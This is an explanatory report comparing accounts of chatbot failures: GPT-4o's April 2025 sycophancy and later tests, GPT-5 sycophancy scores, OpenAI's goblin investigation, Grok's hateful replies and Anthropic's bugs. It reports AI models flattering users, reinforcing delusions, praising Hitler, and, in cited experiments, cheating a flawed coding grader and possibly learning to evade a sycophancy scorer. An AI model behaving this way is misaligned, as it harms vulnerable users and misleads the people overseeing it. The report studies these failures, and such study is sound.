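The theory and the experiments make OpenAI's explanation credible. A reward built from approval can favor agreement, a further change can be enough to make agreement win out, and optimization can turn a slight preference for it into a frequent behavior. None of the researchers had GPT-4o's rewards or weights, so they couldn't show that this happened in April. In the closest experiments, Han's team trained a deployed model on real users' reactions but didn't measure sycophancy, and Papadatos and Freedman measured it without training the model.

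The public reward models that favored agreement had learned from comparisons, not thumbs ratings, so a flaw in OpenAI's primary signal could also have produced some of the sycophancy, including the milder flattery users had noticed before the update. OpenAI could look for such a flaw by scoring agreeing and correcting answers with each of its reward models separately, much as it later audited its rewards after ChatGPT began mentioning goblins.

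Training can strengthen a habit even when no reward model favors it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The team attributes the rise to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. Flattery might spread the same way. The late-March version, GG, was already sycophantic, and if the "fresher data" in the April update included its conversations, the new model could have picked up the habit from them. OpenAI didn't say what that data contained.

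The system prompt may also affect training. Meta's reward models score an answer using both the system prompt and the conversation. If OpenAI's did the same, and the prompt included the line about matching the user's "vibe", an excited reply to an excited user could have earned a higher primary score for following instructions. That is one way a flattering answer's P could rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The line would then have helped cause the fault by changing the model's weights, and deleting it from ChatGPT's prompt on Sunday night wouldn't have reversed that change. OpenAI didn't say in either post which system prompt, if any, it used while training the update.

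## Tests of ChatGPT after the rollback

Outsiders can test a model without knowing how its developer trained it if they can send it questions and count the answers. They may briefly have been able to do this with the April weights. But the published tests used other versions of GPT-4o, so they are better evidence of how well OpenAI's remedies worked than of what went wrong.

### The missing test of the April update

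Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before he left the company, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* on 8 May 2025. He argued that OpenAI hadn't run the right tests, but that this was only part of the story. He wanted to know what a sycophancy test would have shown before the release, and whether the rollback had fixed ChatGPT. By then an outsider using the app could investigate only the second question, because everyone had been on the restored version for more than a week.

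Tests of the restored version can't show what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI may have kept the new prompt after the rollback, so a low rate of sycophancy could be due to either the prompt or the rollback. A high rate would only confirm that GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the April update.

Running the April weights without ChatGPT's system prompt would have given the most direct evidence about the cause. If the model still flattered people, the launch prompt wasn't necessary for the fault, and if it stopped, the prompt was at least part of the cause.

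The Decoder and Neowin disagreed about whether OpenAI's API ever served the April weights, but OpenAI had released the March version of GPT-4o to developers when it announced that version in ChatGPT. Developers could use it through an endpoint named chatgpt-4o-latest, as Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*.

The test wouldn't have needed many questions. Suppose 40 percent of answers from the April weights were sycophantic, compared with 10 percent from the March weights. With 100 questions for each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so a 30-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The tester would have needed results for the March version from before 24 April, or from after the rollback if the endpoint went back to that version.

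Syco-bench, a public benchmark, is suitable for such testing. Its four tests measure whether a model sides with the user in an argument with a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, favors an idea because the user proposed it, and plays along with delusional statements. It runs each model with and without the system prompt from the provider's web interface. Scores on the four tests were only weakly related across models, so a tester who used only one might have missed the April behavior.

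Nobody appears to have published such a test of the April update, and outsiders can no longer run one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February 2026. In March 2025, OpenAI had planned to preserve that month's improvements in a dated version, which developers could have kept using after later updates. As of Wu's study, however, the newest dated version of GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024. Outsiders therefore can't query either the March or the April model, and they would need both for a comparison. Developers whose products called chatgpt-4o-latest in late April 2025 may still have saved answers, but those would help only if it was serving the update at the time.

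### Tests of other versions

The ELEPHANT benchmark measures behaviors such as emotional validation and moral endorsement in personal advice. VentureBeat covered it in connection with the GPT-4o backlash, but co-author Cheng told the outlet that the team had used a version of GPT-4o from late 2024. The results can therefore show that GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the April update, but not how much the update added.

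*Personality and Persuasion*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, reported that GPT-4o was starkly more sycophantic than o3, another OpenAI model, even before the update. If the testers used ChatGPT, both models probably had the line about matching the user's "vibe", which appeared in leaked copies of both system prompts, and if they used the API without a prompt, neither did. Either way, the line alone can't explain the gap. However, the two models differed in many other ways, and a gap that existed before the update doesn't explain the sudden rise in complaints after 24 April.

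Informal tests provide weaker evidence. During the update, an X user asked ChatGPT whether he was among "the smartest, kindest, most morally correct people ever to live", and it replied that he might be closer to that than he realized. After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked whether it thought she was a god. ChatGPT allowed for a metaphorical reading, but said there was no evidence that any human is literally divine. The second answer is more sober, but the questions and users were different, and most chatbots would probably deny that someone is a god more readily than they would deny that someone is unusually kind.

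Users' memories of the releases can be unreliable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers Reddit discussions from July to December 2025. One user claimed that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become too agreeable, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account. The user may have meant a different release, since the version OpenAI later restored was also in use for most of April.

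### The app compared with the API

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how differently the same models behave in the ChatGPT app and in the API. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both settings with 14 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracies, signs of mania and speculative theories, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but wasn't supposed to start it. For the app tests, research assistants copied messages by hand between Kimi K2 and paid ChatGPT accounts. They used temporary chats to keep earlier conversations from influencing later ones, so the study didn't test the effect of memory.

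Two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviors. They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, and one reply could contain several instances. The table gives the average score per reply for some of these behaviors, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Behavior | GPT-4o, app | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, app | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy** | 1.66 (0.25) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.77 (0.26) |
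| **Reinforcing delusions** | 3.57 (0.71) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.06 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.40) |
| **Escalating the drama** | 1.73 (0.41) | 3.01 (0.50) | 0.28 (0.12) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| **Suggesting outside help** | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.27) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| **All four harmful behaviors** | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |

GPT-4o's total for harmful behaviors was 42 percent lower in the app than in the API, while GPT-5's was slightly higher in the app. Researchers who test only through the API, as most do, could therefore overstate the harm from GPT-4o in ChatGPT and slightly understate the harm from GPT-5.

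The result looks different for sycophancy alone, which the graders defined narrowly as overt praise or sycophancy toward the user. GPT-4o's scores in the app and the API differed by 0.32, well within the uncertainty. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by 53 percent in the app and 61 percent in the API. Because the API doesn't normally add ChatGPT's system prompt, the reduction in the API probably came from the new weights. This is close to the comparison missing in April 2025, though for a different pair of models.

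Reinforcing delusions would also count as sycophancy under OpenAI's broader definition, and here GPT-4o's score did seem to depend on the setting, at 6.59 in the API and 3.57 in the app. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT's system prompt caused the difference, because the app may not have been using GPT-4o for every reply. OpenAI had announced on 2 September 2025 that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, according to Wu, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a chat. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API did the same.

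The researchers ran their API tests in early October. If they tested the app at about the same time, some of the replies they attributed to GPT-4o may have come from GPT-5. Their results fit this possibility. In the app, GPT-4o's helpful behaviors outweighed its harmful ones in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. A router meant to detect emotional distress would be more likely to switch models in the conversations about mania or psychosis. Because such a router is part of the configuration but changes which model answers, comparing the app with the API can't cleanly separate a prompt's effect from a model's.

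The app's advantage also faded during a conversation. At first, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much more in the API than in the app, but after the 15th turn the two were about equal. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o in the app recommended professional help early on but began escalating rapidly around the seventh turn. This could happen if instructions lose influence as a chat grows longer, or if a router stopped intervening.

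The study is small, and sycophancy was one of the behaviors its graders agreed on least. Their scores for it had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The main results held with each human grader and with GPT-5 as the grader. None of the tests used the April weights.

The team also found that a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. In mid-August, tests of GPT-5's chat endpoint found about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In early October, using the same opening messages and endpoint name, the team found more helpful behavior than harmful. GPT-4o's results barely changed. Because a company can improve or worsen a model within weeks, a sycophancy score is hard to interpret without the date of the test.

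### Sycophancy scores for GPT-5

In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI explained that it had scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use, and had used the scores as a reward signal in training. This addressed the fault in the training, where OpenAI had said it originated, whereas the Sunday patch had changed the prompt.

On Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for gpt-5-main (which answers without extended reasoning) and 4 for gpt-5-thinking (which reasons first), where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users in early trials of gpt-5-main.

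OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends. Whether the published figures support this depends on the measure:

| Measured by | Comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, fixed test questions | 64% |
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking, fixed test questions | 72% |
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, free users | 69% |
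| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, paying users | 75% |
| **Kirgis and colleagues** | GPT-4o to GPT-5, sycophancy in the app | 53% |
| **Kirgis and colleagues** | GPT-4o to GPT-5, sycophancy in the API | 61% |
| **Kirgis and colleagues** | GPT-4o to GPT-5, reinforcing delusions in the app | 70% |

The independent figures support the direction and rough size of the change OpenAI claimed. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Kirgis's team chose conversations likely to go wrong and added up the strength of each instance, while OpenAI tried to represent ordinary use. OpenAI's figures also have a weakness the independent ones don't. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid what that method detects while keeping subtler forms of sycophancy. That would repeat, in a milder form, the April mistake of judging a model by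 the kind of signal it had been trained to satisfy.

All the reductions are relative to versions of GPT-4o other than the April update, so they don't measure OpenAI's progress since that update. Some sycophancy also remained. GPT-5 averaged 0.78 in the app, which Kirgis's team described as nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. Since every instance scored at least 1, there were at most 78 instances per 100 replies, and fewer if some scored higher.

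Users also continued to complain. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, a user with health anxiety wrote that GPT-5 agreed with everything and gave figures on illnesses that fed the anxiety. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't tell from them whether such complaints were becoming rarer.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

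OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash. It later acknowledged that some of these subscribers preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Their reaction shows why it is hard to rely on users' approval to correct sycophancy, since some people were paying to keep the warmth that others found harmful. In October, Altman said that "some users really love" GPT-4o and that it had harmed others, and promised to keep it available to paying adults.

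OpenAI nevertheless retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By Wu's count, this was 641 days after the model's release, and it had been the default for 451 of them. OpenAI's official reason was falling use, as only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. The Decoder pointed out that this could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

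If that report is accurate, it suggests that changes around the model hadn't been enough. By then OpenAI had edited GPT-4o's instructions, rolled back an update and begun sending sensitive chats to other models. At least one employee, posting as roon, had blamed the model itself, calling it "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and hoping it would die soon. But these views concern GPT-4o as a whole, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop running a model few people used, so the retirement is weak evidence about what had gone wrong in one update ten months earlier.

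### Models after GPT-5

Independent researchers have reported further improvement. In October 2026, Digital Trends, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 performed substantially better than GPT-4o on safety. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence or go along with beliefs that might be delusions. The article gives no rates for either study. Both studies focus more on dangerous forms of agreement than on everyday flattery, so a model could do well in them and still overpraise a business plan.

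OpenAI told the Journal that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. But a model can break those policies in ways unrelated to sycophancy, and no outsider has confirmed the figures.

The best evidence on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, comes from *FIGS*, which compared a baseline prompt with a factual one. The factual prompt clearly reduced Astra's sycophancy, so the model must still have shown some under the baseline prompt. *FIGS* didn't include GPT-4o, so it can't show how much OpenAI's training has improved since April 2025.

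### OpenAI's promises since the rollback

The GPT-5 system card appeared about a week after the Georgetown Law brief had complained about the lack of detail on OpenAI's fixes, and it supplied some of what was missing. The record since the rollback is mixed:

| Promise | What has been visible since | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| **Test for sycophancy before releases** | Scores for GPT-5 in its system card | Yes, at least for GPT-5 |
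| **Change training to reduce sycophancy** | A sycophancy score used as a reward for GPT-5 | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| **Give users more control over personality** | Options to adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm | Yes |
| **Take personal advice more seriously in safety work** | Advice from 170 mental-health professionals, later from more than 80 licensed experts, and a new benchmark | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
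| **Announce even subtle updates** | Published notes on some prompt and personality changes, but large shifts in behavior under an unchanged model name | Partly |
| **Block launches over behavior problems** | No known launch blocked because of sycophancy | Unclear |
| **Let volunteers try updates in an "alpha" phase** | No clear public sign of the program | Unclear |
| **Favor long-term satisfaction in user feedback** | No published details of how OpenAI weighs feedback | Unclear |

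The "unclear" promises are hard for outsiders to check because a blocked launch may leave no public trace, and a company can change how it weighs feedback without announcing it.

OpenAI's promise to announce model changes matters most to outside testers. When OpenAI changes a model without saying so, they can't tell whether a new result comes from different weights, different instructions or a different model answering some of the questions. It would help if OpenAI specified in its release notes which of these it had changed, but testers would also need access to the earlier version, which OpenAI never promised in its announcements.

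## How other incident accounts compare

A year after the April update, OpenAI explained another fault it traced to training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that kept bringing goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their metaphors. This was far less serious than congratulating people for stopping their medication, but this time OpenAI published the kind of evidence that was missing in 2025.

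### The goblin investigation

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked them to include both. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. The figures couldn't establish the cause, since a new model, a new system prompt or a fashion among users could have produced the increase.

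Goblin mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

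An investigator who stopped there would probably have blamed the prompt. Users might also have contributed, since people who pick a nerdy chatbot may ask more about fantasy games.

OpenAI then examined the training. With help from Codex, its coding assistant, it compared how the reward signals had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that contained neither. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Differences in what users asked can't explain this result, because the compared answers were to the same task.

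OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it had audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with the reward favoring creatures in 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to favor or disfavor creatures in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favor them in 16 or more of 21 about 1.3 percent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence, but OpenAI picked this reward because it stood out from others, and checking many rewards makes a chance finding more likely.

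The audit explained the goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of all mentions appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. It had applied the reward only with the prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. As an example with invented figures, if mentions tripled from 30 to 90 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 to 3 per thousand without it.

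This test varied both the weights and the prompt, which makes it close to the comparison that nobody published for the April update. If the prompt alone had been at fault, the count without the prompt would have stayed flat. The test doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward was the source, since any other training change that encouraged mentions of creatures could have raised both counts, so that part of the explanation depends on the audit.

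OpenAI thinks the habit spread through a feedback loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate some of its own answers, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

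Later events fit this explanation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy option but still mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had, so by then the habit could occur without the prompt.

### When a prompt helps train a fault

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Employees who tested the new model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. As in April 2025, OpenAI used a prompt to patch a training fault, but this time it said so plainly. As a lasting fix, it removed the reward that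 favored creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data.

OpenAI also published a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from Codex's instructions and starts GPT-5.5 with the rest. Anyone with Codex could run the same model with and without the patch and compare how often it mentioned goblins.

The case also shows that a prompt and a reward can together cause a behavior. OpenAI wrote the Nerdy prompt and rewarded answers that suited it, which changed the weights that all the personalities shared. Deleting the prompt removed the setting where goblins were most common, but it couldn't undo the training. The "vibe" line might have worked the same way on GPT-4o, but there is no comparable evidence that it did.

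Rewarding a habit under one prompt doesn't always spread it to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. A Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and an average of 50.5 percent under the others. But when the researchers trained with a prompt they call "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

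The average gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8 when the researchers first taught a model the goblin habit with no added system prompt, then taught it again under a specific one. OpenAI's feedback loop could have had a similar effect if the reused answers taught the model to mention goblins outside the Nerdy setting. The experiment can't confirm this, because its models were much smaller than ChatGPT's and learned from examples rather than from a reward.

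Zhao and colleagues also ran a version of the full comparison between weights and prompts. They trained a model to accept harmful requests, then measured how often it and the original model did so under three conditions:

| | No system prompt | Prompt to refuse | Prompt to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| **Model trained to accept** | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

The prompt to refuse reduced the trained model's acceptance by almost three quarters, although the original model had never needed it. The table also shows that a bad prompt can produce similar behavior to bad training, since the original model accepted about three times in four when prompted to do so.

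A prompt patch hardly changes some trained habits. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with a flawed grader that let it pass coding tasks by cheating. The model cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

### What the goblin account adds

Of the elements used earlier to assess OpenAI's 2025 posts, supporting evidence improved the most. OpenAI showed how a particular reward had scored the unwanted behavior and tracked the behavior through training. It also connected each remedy to a stated cause, which it hadn't done for the thumbs signal.

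The goblin account still has gaps. OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test. It also didn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favored goblins so strongly, and it acknowledged that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Outsiders can test the patch in Codex but can't inspect the reward or the training data.

Part of the difference is that mentions of goblins are easy to count. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that phrase counts measure surface language, while a test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. But OpenAI had an automatic sycophancy score by August 2025, so it could have audited the April rewards in much the same way.

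OpenAI also had more time in the goblin case, publishing its account about five months after the first measurements, compared with a week after the April 2025 release. Disclosure was probably less risky too, because admitting that a model mentioned goblins too often doesn't suggest that it hurt anyone.

It is less clear whether the lasting remedy worked. Wu and colleagues reviewed models from eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest releases. Such measurements can also go out of date quickly. Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version three days after release, under the same API name.

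### xAI's explanations for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI blamed instructions for two failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025. On 14 May, the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. Gizmodo and CNBC each confirmed the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

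xAI responded two days later. It said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, as Neowin (2025) reported. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement quoted by IT-Online. xAI said the person had got around its review process, but didn't name them. It restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it also promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

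xAI's statement gave a precise time for the prompt change but did not include the altered text or any test results. Grok's replies to users mentioned instructions to treat the genocide claim as real, which fits xAI's explanation, but chatbots' descriptions of their own prompts are unreliable.

A changed prompt is still a plausible explanation. New instructions can take effect within minutes, and this fault appeared suddenly, with Grok's replies returning to one subject whatever the user asked. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions about South Africa from mainstream academic sources. Restoring an old prompt is also better evidence of the cause than adding a counter-instruction, because it reverses the suspected change, though xAI could have altered something else at the same time.

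In February 2025, xAI admitted that Grok's prompt had shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation, and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. The company removed the instructions, but in tests that April Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggested that fine-tuning or adjustments to the model's output might be the reason. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for transparency about such controls as well.

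The second failure came on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed a directive from the prompt that day. On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI gave a fuller explanation that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that ran before the model received its input had brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. To find the lines responsible, staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments", and they identified three. One told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and another told it to reply like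 a human and keep the post engaging. The remaining one is strikingly similar to ChatGPT's old "vibe" line: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."

According to xAI, this instruction made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful. This account makes it more plausible that telling a model to match people's tone can change the substance of its replies. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT's "vibe" line did so in April, since Grok was answering public threads that could contain extremist posts.

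xAI's method was the right one for a suspected prompt fault, but the company didn't publish the results. It gave no rate of hateful replies with or without each line. It also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the statement quoted by NDTV, which goes further than such a test can. Removing a line while keeping the weights fixed can show that the line mattered, but another model might have handled the same line safely. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by the toxic replies, because the models behind chatbots first learn from unfiltered online data.

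Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days before the failure, so the old instructions may have been running with a newer model. xAI didn't address this possibility in the quoted statement.

Outsiders couldn't check the explanation against the prompts xAI had promised to publish in May. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness was absent from the history of the published prompts. That fits xAI's claim that the text came from other code, but it also means that people reading those prompts couldn't have seen the problem. Willison noted that xAI updated the collection by hand and urged it to automate the updates.

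Publication worked better a few days later, when outsiders could at least read xAI's patch for Grok 4. xAI explained that the model had searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and had searched for Musk's views when users asked for its own. Willison (2025) reported on 15 July that the company had changed the prompts to reduce both problems and shared the details on GitHub. The company's GitHub page, which now uses the name SpaceXAI, still listed the prompt collection in August 2026.

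### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

A chatbot can also go wrong when its weights, prompt, memory and tools are all sound. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced weeks of poor answers from the company's Claude models to bugs in the systems that run them.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August 2025. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

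The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third made a shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes return completely wrong results on Google's TPU chips. Anthropic showed a short test program that produced the error on those chips but ran correctly on ordinary processors. Such a test is clear evidence of an infrastructure fault, because it needs neither a system prompt nor a judgment about whether an answer is good.

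Anthropic confirmed the third bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

The third bug also shows how a workaround can conceal a fault. In December 2024, engineers added code to deal with a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug. A prompt patch carries a similar risk if a developer later deletes it.

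Infrastructure bugs probably didn't cause the April flattery. Anthropic's bugs produced stray characters, broken code and answers that varied with the server, while GPT-4o's answers were fluent and consistently too favorable to the user. OpenAI employees had also noticed the over-the-top validation before the public release.

In April 2026, Anthropic attributed another decline in quality mostly to product settings. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes: a shorter default reasoning time, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new system prompt instruction to write less. The company quoted the instruction, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm from it. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed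 a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A small drop on one test could be chance, though that is less likely because it appeared in two models. Anthropic still gave more evidence than xAI, because it published both the suspect line and a measured effect. It had added the line to curb Opus 4.7's tendency to be wordy, so a prompt patch for one trained habit had damaged something else. Anthropic reverted the prompt and promised to test every future change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model.

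### The cases side by side

| Case | Layer blamed | First remedy | Lasting remedy | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o flattery, April 2025** | Training | Prompt patch | Rollback, then a sycophancy reward for GPT-5 | A causal account without measurements |
| **Goblins, 2025–26** | Training, through the reward for one personality | Retirement of Nerdy, then a prompt patch in Codex | Removal of the reward and filtering of training data | Usage figures, a reward audit and a comparison with and without the prompt |
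| **Grok, May 2025** | System prompt | Return to the earlier prompt | Public prompts, stricter review and constant monitoring | Time of the change, but not its text |
| **Grok, July 2025** | Old instructions added by upstream code | Temporary shutdown of the bot | Removal of the old code and a redesign of the system | Three suspect lines, but no test results |
| **Claude, August–September 2025** | Serving infrastructure | Corrected routing and reversal of faulty changes | More precise word selection and continuous quality tests | Dates, shares of requests and test code |
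| **Claude Code, March–April 2026** | Reasoning setting, deletion bug and system prompt | Reversal of two changes and a bug fix | Tests on each model for every prompt change | Text of the suspect line and a 3 percent drop on one test |
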